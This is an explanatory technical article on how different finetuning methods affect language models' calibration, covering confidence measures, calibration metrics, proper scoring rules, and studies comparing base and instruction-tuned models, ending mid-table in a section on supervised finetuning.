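# Uncertainty-aware and uncertainty-agnostic finetuning of language models: what each teaches a model about its own confidence

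## What the two kinds of finetuning are, and how confidence is measured

A large language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then finetune it by training it further on much less data so that it answers questions, follows instructions or works through problems. Most finetuning is uncertainty-agnostic, which means it rewards the model for right answers regardless of its confidence. Some is uncertainty-aware and trains the confidence as well, aiming for answers given with 70% confidence to be right about 70% of the time.

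Suppose two finetuned models are asked for the capital of Kazakhstan, and both answer Almaty, which lost that status in 1997. The first model reports 95% confidence, as it does for every answer. The second reports 40%, and about 40% of the answers it gives at that confidence are right. An accuracy test gives both models zero for this question, but the second model's low confidence gives a user a reason to look the answer up.

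Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them flags its errors. They also reviewed the public documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3. All nine report dozens of capability and safety scores, but none reports whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include this information.

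### What the training signal depends on

Language models are usually trained in stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Supervised finetuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example. Preference tuning uses judgments of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to these judgments, while direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. Models that reason at length often go through another stage, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) or, more plainly, correctness-only reward. A common algorithm for it, GRPO, samples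 several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Any of these stages can change all of a model's weights or use a method called LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

Finetuning is *uncertainty-agnostic* when its loss or reward depends only on the answer, or on which answer people prefer, and not on whether the model's confidence was accurate. It is *uncertainty-aware* when it explicitly represents uncertainty or scores the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one model of each kind. The first model received a reward only for correctness. The second also had to state its confidence, and the researchers subtracted the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome from its correctness reward. The first model earns the same reward for a lucky guess as for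 a well-founded correct answer. The second loses 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90% confidence and 0.04 for a wrong answer at 20%.

Supervised training has a similar pair. The standard loss raises the probability of each token in the example answer. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo, 2024) replaces it with a loss that concentrates the model's probabilities when its top choice matches the example's token and spreads them out when it doesn't.

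SFT counts as uncertainty-agnostic even though its loss is a function of a probability, because that probability is the one the model assigns to the example's wording. The loss doesn't measure whether the model's own answer would have been right, and in a long example most of it comes from phrasing. When the answer is a single token, the probability of the wording is nearly the same as the model's probability of answering correctly, so the label "agnostic" fits SFT less well.

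Two other cases are harder to fit to the definition. The first is label smoothing, which takes a little probability away from the right answer in the training target and spreads it evenly over all the options. With four options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for the right option drops from 1 to 0.925 and each wrong option gets 0.025. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, use it to counter the overconfidence they find after SFT. The even spread explicitly represents uncertainty, so the method counts as uncertainty-aware, though only just. The amount of smoothing is the same whether the model had the question right or wrong, and Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that it encourages lower confidence on every example. There is therefore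 no reason to expect it to teach the model which answers to doubt.

In the other case, the data makes finetuning uncertainty-aware even though the loss is standard. The model is shown a question and its own answer, followed by "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No", and is trained on the true reply with ordinary cross-entropy. This is the same formula as in SFT and has no term for uncertainty, but the target is now the correctness of the model's own answer. If *c* is the probability of "Yes", the loss is −log *c* when the answer was right and −log(1 − *c*) when it was wrong, so it scores only the model's confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) includes such examples in the training data for what it calls simply SFT, and that part of its SFT is uncertainty-aware by the definition here.

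### Four kinds of confidence

*Token confidence* is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. On a free-text answer, it is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and six give 0.53. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases. Nearly every free-text answer can also be worded in other ways, which is harder to correct for. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, give the example of a multiple-choice test with an extra option that means the same as an existing one. A model should split its probability between the two, so each looks half as likely as the idea they share.

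*Sampled confidence* avoids this problem by counting meanings. An evaluator asks the model the same question ten times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The confidence in an answer is the share of samples in its group, so if seven of the ten mean "Astana", the confidence in "Astana" is 0.7. This takes a lot of computation. Kapoor and colleagues drew ten samples per question and needed a second model to judge which ones meant the same thing. The result also depends on the sampling settings. If the model always picks its most probable token, all ten samples agree and the confidence is 1, whatever the underlying probabilities were.

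*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase in the model's text. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), gives the model the question and its own response and asks for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users of a chatbot, and other programs that read its output, generally can see only stated confidence. Token confidence requires access to the model's probabilities.

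To measure *self-evaluation confidence*, researchers use the yes/no question above. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the model is asked which American-born Sinclair won the 1930 Nobel Prize for Literature and answers Sinclair Lewis. The researchers then ask it the yes/no question and divide the probability of "Yes" as the next token by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.72 and "No" has 0.08, with other tokens sharing the rest, the self-evaluation confidence is 0.9. A variant that uses "True" and "False" is called P(True).

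### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 0.7 confidence should be correct. Discrimination, a different property, is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the groups' sizes:

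$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

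For example, a model might give 100 answers, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.6, and get 30 right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, and each group is half the total, so ECE is 0.15. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Right and wrong answers are each split evenly between the two confidence levels, so the right answer has higher confidence a quarter of the time, lower confidence a quarter of the time, and the same confidence half the time. AUROC is therefore 0.5.

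If the model instead writes 0.6 under every answer, its ECE falls to 0, because it is right 60 times in 100. By this standard measure, it is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is still 0.5, so its confidence still doesn't help someone decide which answers to check.

The Brier score catches part of what ECE misses. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The four models below all get 60 answers out of 100 right:

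| Confidence | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half, 0.6 on half | 30 and 30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.285 |
| 0.6 on all | 60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 45 and 15 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.150 |
| 0.99 on half, 0.95 on half | 45 and 15 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.365 |

The third model is the most desirable of the four. The fourth separates right from wrong answers just as well, but its confidence is far too high, and it has the worst Brier score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains how scores of this family split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For the Brier score, the uncertainty part depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all four models. Discrimination lowers the third and fourth models' scores by 0.09 each, but miscalibration raises the fourth's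 by about 0.215.

Another weakness of ECE matters for any comparison of a model before and after training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. If a model is always 95% sure and its accuracy improves from 60% to 80%, its ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.15 even though its confidence hasn't changed.

### When the four kinds disagree

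A model can be calibrated in one kind of confidence but not another, and the same is true of discrimination. Damani and colleagues measured stated confidence and token confidence in their correctness-only model, which was right on 63% of questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would get by writing "100%" under every answer. Its token confidence had nearly the same ECE, 0.36, but an AUROC of 0.72, so only the token confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

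Stated confidence was less well calibrated than token confidence in several other measurements. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of small instruction-tuned models averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence on a multiple-choice exam had an ECE of 0.561 in African languages, compared with 0.429 for token confidence, while in English the two were about equal. But after RLHF, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token confidence, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), because preference tuning may have degraded the token probabilities.

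Some of this disagreement comes from how confidence is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets. It kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability. Token confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so stated confidence discriminated better than token confidence after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. The average ECE of token confidence barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, but only because overconfidence had replaced underconfidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change of prompt reversed which kind of confidence discriminated better,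 by more than noise could explain. A claim that a finetuning method ruins a model's calibration is therefore incomplete without the kind of confidence measured and, for token confidence, the prompt used.

### Proper scoring rules

Training a model to report its confidence requires a score that the model cannot improve by misreporting. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt at such a score, in 1950. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other stated probability does as well.

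The Brier score passes. Let the answer be right with probability *p* and let the model state *q*. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on *q*, and the first is zero only at *q* = *p*. Training on the unsquared distance between confidence and outcome, which looks like an equally natural score, would teach a model to exaggerate. A model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.

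Rewarding only correctness gives a model no incentive to state one confidence over another, because the expected reward is *p* whether it states 0.2 or 0.99. It does affect token and sampled confidence, because these are the probability of giving the answer. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 questions apart, and the correct answer is A for 60 of them and B for 40. If the model answers A with probability *s*, its expected accuracy is 0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*), or 0.4 + 0.2*s*, which is highest at *s* = 1. The best policy is therefore to answer A every time, with full token and sampled confidence, and be wrong on 40 of the 100 questions. Ma and colleagues prove a related result for a single question, showing that without a term that keeps the answers varied, putting all the probability on one right answer achieves the best possible reward.

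Cross-entropy gives a different result on the same 100 questions. Its expected value, −0.6 log *s* − 0.4 log(1 − *s*), is lowest at *s* = 0.6, the true frequency. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, and minimizing it is maximum-likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a statistical model. A model with *s* = 0.6 gets only 52% right if it samples its answers, but 60% if it always gives its most probable answer, and its token confidence in that answer matches this accuracy.

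This reasoning applies only to the best attainable score on the questions a model trains on. A proper score does not guarantee that training reaches that optimum, or that the result carries over to other questions. Still, base models learn by cross-entropy alone, over far more text than any finetuning uses, so we have reason to expect their token confidence on questions with one-token answers to be roughly right before finetuning begins.

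## Base models against instruction-tuned models: where calibration comes from and when it is lost

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared GPT-4's token confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, before and after post-training (the finetuning stages that turn a base model into an assistant). Confidence and accuracy nearly matched in the base model, but post-training made the match much worse.

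Cross-entropy acts directly on the probability of a one-letter answer, but in free text no part of the loss refers to the probability of an answer's meaning. A model could therefore be well calibrated about its next token and still badly calibrated about the capital of Kazakhstan. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models are calibrated about meanings too, provided they answer directly. The paper also proposed an explanation, which suggests when finetuning should destroy this calibration.

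### How the study measured confidence

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for GPT-4o and its predecessors), GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-style math). Each prompt contained five example questions with answers, to get the model to answer in one of three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for math only) step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

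For each question, the researchers drew 50 samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. They computed sampled confidence by counting the largest group of samples with the same meaning as the model's answer, using a second model as judge where simple text matching was not enough. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces the sharply separated groups with overlapping averages and gives values on a similar scale.

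### Why a low cross-entropy loss can imply calibration

Suppose a base model has 70% confidence in its most common answer on a large set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. There is an easy way to lower its loss. On each of these questions, multiply the probability of every string that expresses the most common answer by 6/7, and the probability of every other string by 4/3. The probabilities still sum to 1, and the confidence is now 60%. On the 60% of questions where the most common answer is right, the loss rises by log(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40% it falls by log(4/3), or 0.288. The average saving per question is

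$$0.4\log\tfrac{4}{3} - 0.6\log\tfrac{7}{6} \approx 0.023$$

The adjustment changes the probability of every wording of an answer by the same factor, so it doesn't matter how the reference answer is worded. A similar adjustment in the other direction would help an underconfident model, and neither adjustment would help a calibrated one.

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that, for yes/no predictions under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, then wherever it predicts *v* the outcome occurs with frequency *v*, and no other number has a lower expected loss. If it is not calibrated, replacing each *v* with the true frequency lowers the loss.

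This kind of optimality is local, so a predictor can have it and still be far from the best possible. For example, a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is locally optimal, because replacing 0.6 with any other single number would not improve its predictions.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the result to text. Let *c* be the model's confidence in its most common group of answers to a question, and let τ be any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. Each τ defines an adjustment that multiplies the probability of every string in that group by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. A model is *locally loss-optimal* if no choice of τ lowers its expected cross-entropy. They prove that a model is locally loss-optimal exactly when its sampled confidence is perfectly calibrated, for any model,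 any distribution of questions and any way of grouping the answers.

To see why, let *r* be 1 when the most common answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. As the adjustment grows from zero, the expected loss initially changes at the rate

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(r-c)\bigr]$$

In a calibrated model, the average of *r* equals *c* at every confidence level, so this rate is zero for every τ. Because the loss is convex in the size of the adjustment, a zero rate at the start means that no adjustment lowers the loss. If the average of *r* is below *c* at some level, a negative τ there lowers the loss, and if the average is above *c*, a positive τ does.

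The researchers also proved an approximate version for models that are only nearly optimal. For cross-entropy, if the best such adjustment would lower the loss by *s* per answer, the calibration error is at most $\sqrt{s/2}$. In the example above, *s* is 0.023, so the bound is 0.106, close to the actual gap of 0.1. Local optimality is a demanding condition, because a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy adds only 0.023 per answer to the loss. A model can therefore have a very good loss and still be noticeably miscalibrated.

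### Why the model must be able to predict its own answer

Minimizing a proper loss doesn't always calibrate a model, because the model may be unable to make the necessary adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes/no data. In their data, the true probability of "yes" is 0 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 1 on the right. An S-shaped curve cannot follow those steps, so even the one with the lowest loss is miscalibrated.

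A large neural network can represent far more shapes, but a language model has a different difficulty. It writes one token at a time, so lowering its confidence in "Astana" can mean changing the probabilities of tokens that come before the name. Nakkiran and colleagues worked out the required change. Before rescaling, the probability of each possible next token must be multiplied by

$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(c)} - 1\bigr)\,g$$

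where *g* is the probability that the finished answer will belong to the most common group if the model writes that token next. Reducing a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 takes $e^{\tau(c)} = 0.643$. If an opening "The" reveals nothing about which city will follow, the changes to the first token are:

| First token | Chance that the answer will be Astana | Factor | Factor after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
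| "Astana" | 1 | 0.643 | 0.857 |
| "The" | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "Almaty" | 0 | 1 | 1.333 |

The probability of "The" stays the same, and the correction comes later in the sentence, when the model names the city. To apply these factors, the model must estimate its own confidence before it writes anything, and also where each possible token would lead.

The theory therefore has an extra condition, which is that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. A base model should be calibrated on questions that meet this condition. The model doesn't have to know which answer is right, so researchers can check the condition without an answer key. It is easy to meet when the question asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, but hard when it asks for a long calculation, because the model arrives at its answer only by working through the steps.

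### Which steps have a proof

There is a full proof that calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality, and another that a small circuit added to the model could carry out the adjustment, given running estimates of what the answer will be. The second proof shows only that a slightly larger model could represent the adjustment, not that training would find it.

The remaining step assumes that pretraining leaves no improvement unused if the model could easily learn it. Błasiok and colleagues partly support this with a proof that training produces calibration if it minimizes the sum of loss and a complexity penalty, among models that can absorb such adjustments with little added complexity. Nobody has shown that ordinary training behaves like this idealized procedure. Since a ten-point gap raises the loss so little, the assumption is stronger than the phrase "easy improvement" suggests,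 and the argument depends heavily on the experiments.

The theory also requires the loss to be locally optimal on each question set, although no developer pretrains a model on TriviaQA alone. Nakkiran and colleagues find this condition plausible for sets that resemble a sizable part of the pretraining text. They expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because a model that matches what people write could be confidently wrong there.

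Calibration depends on the loss on new questions, but training lowers the loss on its own examples. Pretraining uses so much text that the two losses stay close. Błasiok and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of image classifiers fit small datasets almost perfectly, so the two losses diverged and the classifiers were poorly calibrated. SFT could have the same problem even though it minimizes cross-entropy. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that more steps of training on small instruction datasets nearly always made calibration worse. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from preference tuning or correctness-only reward, though it doesn't rule it out.

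### Base models that answer directly

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence, on both trivia and math. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model's samples disagree more often, so its confidence is lower, which matches its lower accuracy. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the absence of a size effect may be specific to confidence measured by sampling.

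On competition-style math, for example, the Qwen3-14B base model had a calibration error of 0.03 or less in both direct styles. In the other four settings (the base model with reasoning, and the instruction-tuned model in all three styles), the error ranged from 0.154 to 0.951. An error of 0.951 is possible only if a model gives nearly the same answer in every sample and is almost always wrong. This figure may overstate the loss of calibration. Qwen models sometimes started reasoning when the prompt asked for a short answer, and the researchers discarded those responses, so the ones they kept may be unrepresentative.

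Token confidence shows a similar contrast. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 in the base models and from 0.262 to 0.400 in the tuned ones. The direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact figures, because the paper's tables are inconsistent on whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy.

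### What instruction tuning changes

Many of the instruction-tuned models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To find out which training stage caused this, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT only, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since SFT minimizes cross-entropy, whereas DPO rewards a wider margin between preferred and rejected answers. But this is a single comparison with one SFT dataset.

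Measurements of token confidence suggest that the damage starts earlier. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested successive versions of Olmo 2, a model whose developers published each stage, and found worse calibration than in the base model after every kind of post-training. Huang and colleagues did the same with Tülu 3, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B. They counted the answers with token confidence of at least 0.95. If that confidence were calibrated, no more than 5% of those answers would be wrong:

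| Version | Share of all answers with confidence of at least 0.95 | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 4% |
| After SFT | 14.4% | 8% |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 12% |
| After correctness-only reward | 28.5% | 13% |

The base model meets the 5% standard and the SFT version already misses it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Mistral result. SFT teaches a model a standard way to phrase its answers, which can make the wording more probable while the choice between answers stays as uncertain as before. That would raise token confidence but not sampled confidence. The SFT datasets also differed.

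Part of the overconfidence comes from the chat format rather than the weights. Huang and colleagues gave tuned models the same questions with and without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. Llama-3-8B made 18 errors with confidence of at least 0.95 as a base model, 637 after tuning with the template, and 108 after tuning without it. Removing the template eliminated 85% of the increase in Llama, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 49% in Mistral-7B. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the changed weights cause most of the increase. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also attribute some of the miscalibration to the conversational format, citing evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

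The base model retains the information needed for calibration, even for answers it didn't write. Tan and colleagues fed tuned models' answers to the corresponding base models and used the base models' average token probability as the confidence. On TriviaQA, this cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ECE fell proportionally less on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 0.453 to 0.246 for the Llama model and from 0.556 to 0.316 for the Qwen model, so a base model's probabilities are not reliable on every dataset.

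### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Base models that were calibrated on math when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first, so math itself is not the cause of the miscalibration. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong numbers. The confidence is 0.6, so a calibrated model's most common answer would be wrong on 40% of such questions, but these models were wrong on hardly any. This gap also makes majority voting useful, because the vote is right almost every time on questions where a single solution is right only 60% of the time.

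Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K too, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory explains why calibration is lost, since a model can't predict its answer before working through the problem, but it doesn't explain whether the model ends up overconfident or underconfident.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found a related difference between confidence before and after reasoning. They measured how concentrated the token probabilities were in several finetuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the version trained with correctness-only reward, concentration at the first token predicted success on math problems worse than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.32. Average concentration over all the tokens was useful for selecting among completed solutions, and voting among only the most confident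 10% raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. However, the first token is often part of a stock opening, so its concentration is a weak test of whether the model can foresee its answer.

### A direct test of self-prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition more directly on GSM8K. They sampled 50 responses per question in each of the three styles from five Qwen2.5 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and style, they then trained a small LoRA to produce the model's own final answer, right or wrong, immediately from the question. In the reasoning style, the LoRA had to produce, without reasoning first, the answer that the model would have reached by reasoning.

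If a model could predict itself perfectly, the LoRA's loss on new questions would equal the entropy of the model's answers, which is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. The further the loss is above that entropy, the worse the model predicts itself. Across the 15 combinations, those with a small gap also had small calibration errors. The combinations where both were large were the reasoning ones and the 0.5B model answering in sentences.

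The reasoning cases differ from the others in many ways, such as length, so they provide little evidence about self-prediction in particular. The 0.5B model is better evidence. It answered directly, as larger models did while staying calibrated, and its calibration failed where its self-prediction failed. But that is one data point, and the whole test covers one model family and one set of questions.

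### The match with human uncertainty

Pretraining trains a model to reproduce the distribution of text that people write. If finetuning moves the model away from that distribution, the model may also become less likely to be uncertain about the same questions as people. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested this in 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

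The study's clearest results come from 421 general-knowledge questions that earlier researchers had put to older adults. It measured human uncertainty by how evenly people's choices split among the four options, and model uncertainty by how widely the model spread its token probabilities. The two had a weak to moderate positive correlation, which was lower in the instruction-tuned models on nearly every measure. Instruction tuning also worsened calibration on many measures. Calibration is distinct from similarity to human uncertainty, since a model may know the answer to a question that divides people.

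The effect was less consistent elsewhere. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, their uncertainty had almost no relation to how long people took to respond, before or after tuning, and some measures of calibration improved with tuning. Even on multiple choice, the output probabilities capture only part of what a model represents about human uncertainty. The researchers fitted a linear model to the internal activations of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, and its predictions correlated with human uncertainty at about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for any measure based on the output.

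## Supervised finetuning on answers alone

Supervised finetuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining and often goes through them several times. A large model can therefore memorize the answers and, in doing so, learn a level of confidence that is wrong for new questions.

### What a memorized training set teaches

Suppose a training set has 1,000 yes/no questions. The answer is "yes" for 700 of them, and nothing but the exact wording of a question indicates which. The best honest confidence in "yes" is 0.7, and its expected loss is

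$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

nats per question (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural).

On the training set, however, a large model can do much better by linking each wording to its label. If it gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, its training loss is 0.01 nats per question. It has also learned to be 99% sure. New questions match nothing it has memorized, and answering "yes" to them with the same confidence costs

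$$-0.7\ln 0.99 - 0.3\ln 0.01 \approx 1.39$$

nats per question, which is twice the cost of saying 0.5 every time. Lowering the confidence to 0.7 would save 0.78 nats on each new question but add 0.35 on each training question. The model is therefore close to locally loss-optimal on the training set and far from it everywhere else.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that neural networks are often well calibrated on their training data throughout training, and that their calibration worsens on new data by no more than their performance does. The memorizing model fits this description. It is 99% confident on both training and new questions, but its accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, so its ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.29. As training continues indefinitely, its confidence approaches 100% and its ECE on new questions approaches its error rate of 0.3.

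Stopping finetuning before the model memorizes its data often gives better calibration but can leave the model less accurate. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions, using the same number of training steps in each run. One pass over 51,200 solutions gave an average accuracy of 17.2% on hard math and science questions, while 128 passes over 400 solutions gave 38.4%. After 128 passes, the model's top prediction matched every token of the training solutions, and its loss on held-out solutions had been rising. Part of the gain came from learning to finish answers, which the single-pass models did only 24% of the time.

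In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) also report a rising loss alongside steady accuracy. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 300 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. Between the fourth and tenth passes, accuracy on the remaining questions went from 22% to 25%, but the typical probability the model assigned to a token in the reference solutions fell from 0.13 to 0.025. This doesn't prove that the model was overconfident in its final answers, because a question can have several valid solutions and the model may have preferred another one. However, Ruan and colleagues report that calibration also worsened.

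Finetuning can also make a model overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) studied RoBERTa, an older model pretrained to fill in missing words. Before finetuning, its ECE on filling in missing words was between 0.03 and 0.08 on seven sets of text. After three passes of finetuning to recognize duplicate questions, its average confidence was nearly 100% on unrelated Wikipedia passages, higher than on the finetuning task itself. He, Chen and Zhu attribute this to the loss of features learned in pretraining. Similarly, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, even those unlikely to appear in the tuning data. Memorized labels alone don't obviously explain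 either result.

### Whether confidence still puts answers in the right order

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung, 2026) is the largest comparison of confidence before and after SFT. They finetuned six models on three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and grade-school math (GSM8K). Each training set had 7,000 to 10,000 examples, and training stopped when the score on held-out examples no longer improved. They then applied twelve confidence measures for each model and task, giving 216 combinations. Some measures use token probabilities. Others use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, to get several outputs for the same input and check how well they agree.

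A translation is better or worse rather than right or wrong, so ECE doesn't apply. The study uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. To compute it, discard the answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of those that remain. Then compare the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and for an ideal order that discards the worst answers first:

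$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{confidence}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose four answers, ordered from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong and right. As the least confident answers are removed one at a time, the share of right answers among those remaining goes from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.667. The ideal order averages 0.792 and a random one 0.5, so PRR is (0.667 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or about 0.57. A PRR of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means one no better than chance, and a negative value means one worse than chance.

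This measure depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it is a form of discrimination, although Flores and colleagues call it calibration. If a model's confidence rose from 0.7 to 0.99 on every answer, the measure would not change.

PRR got worse after finetuning in 112 of the 216 combinations (statistically significant in 43) and better in 104 (statistically significant in 47). The study's conclusion is that SFT changes confidence substantially and in a direction nobody can predict beforehand.

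The near-even split is less informative than it looks. Several of the measures, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, go up when the model is less sure, and according to the appendix, their PRR values mirror those of the other measures. On BART's translations, for example, PRR rose by 0.209 for average token probability and fell by 0.208 for average token entropy. Both numbers describe the same improvement, yet the tally appears to count one as better and the other as worse. Because the tally includes both kinds of measure, even improvement in every case would look like a near-even split. This doesn't affect the total of 90 significant changes, so the finding that confidence often changes is sound.

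Average token probability needs no correction, and its changes in PRR show more of a pattern:

| Model | Translation | SQuAD | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | +0.209 | +0.626 | −0.467 |
| Flan-T5 | +0.335 | +0.128 | −0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.092 | +0.081 | −0.257 |
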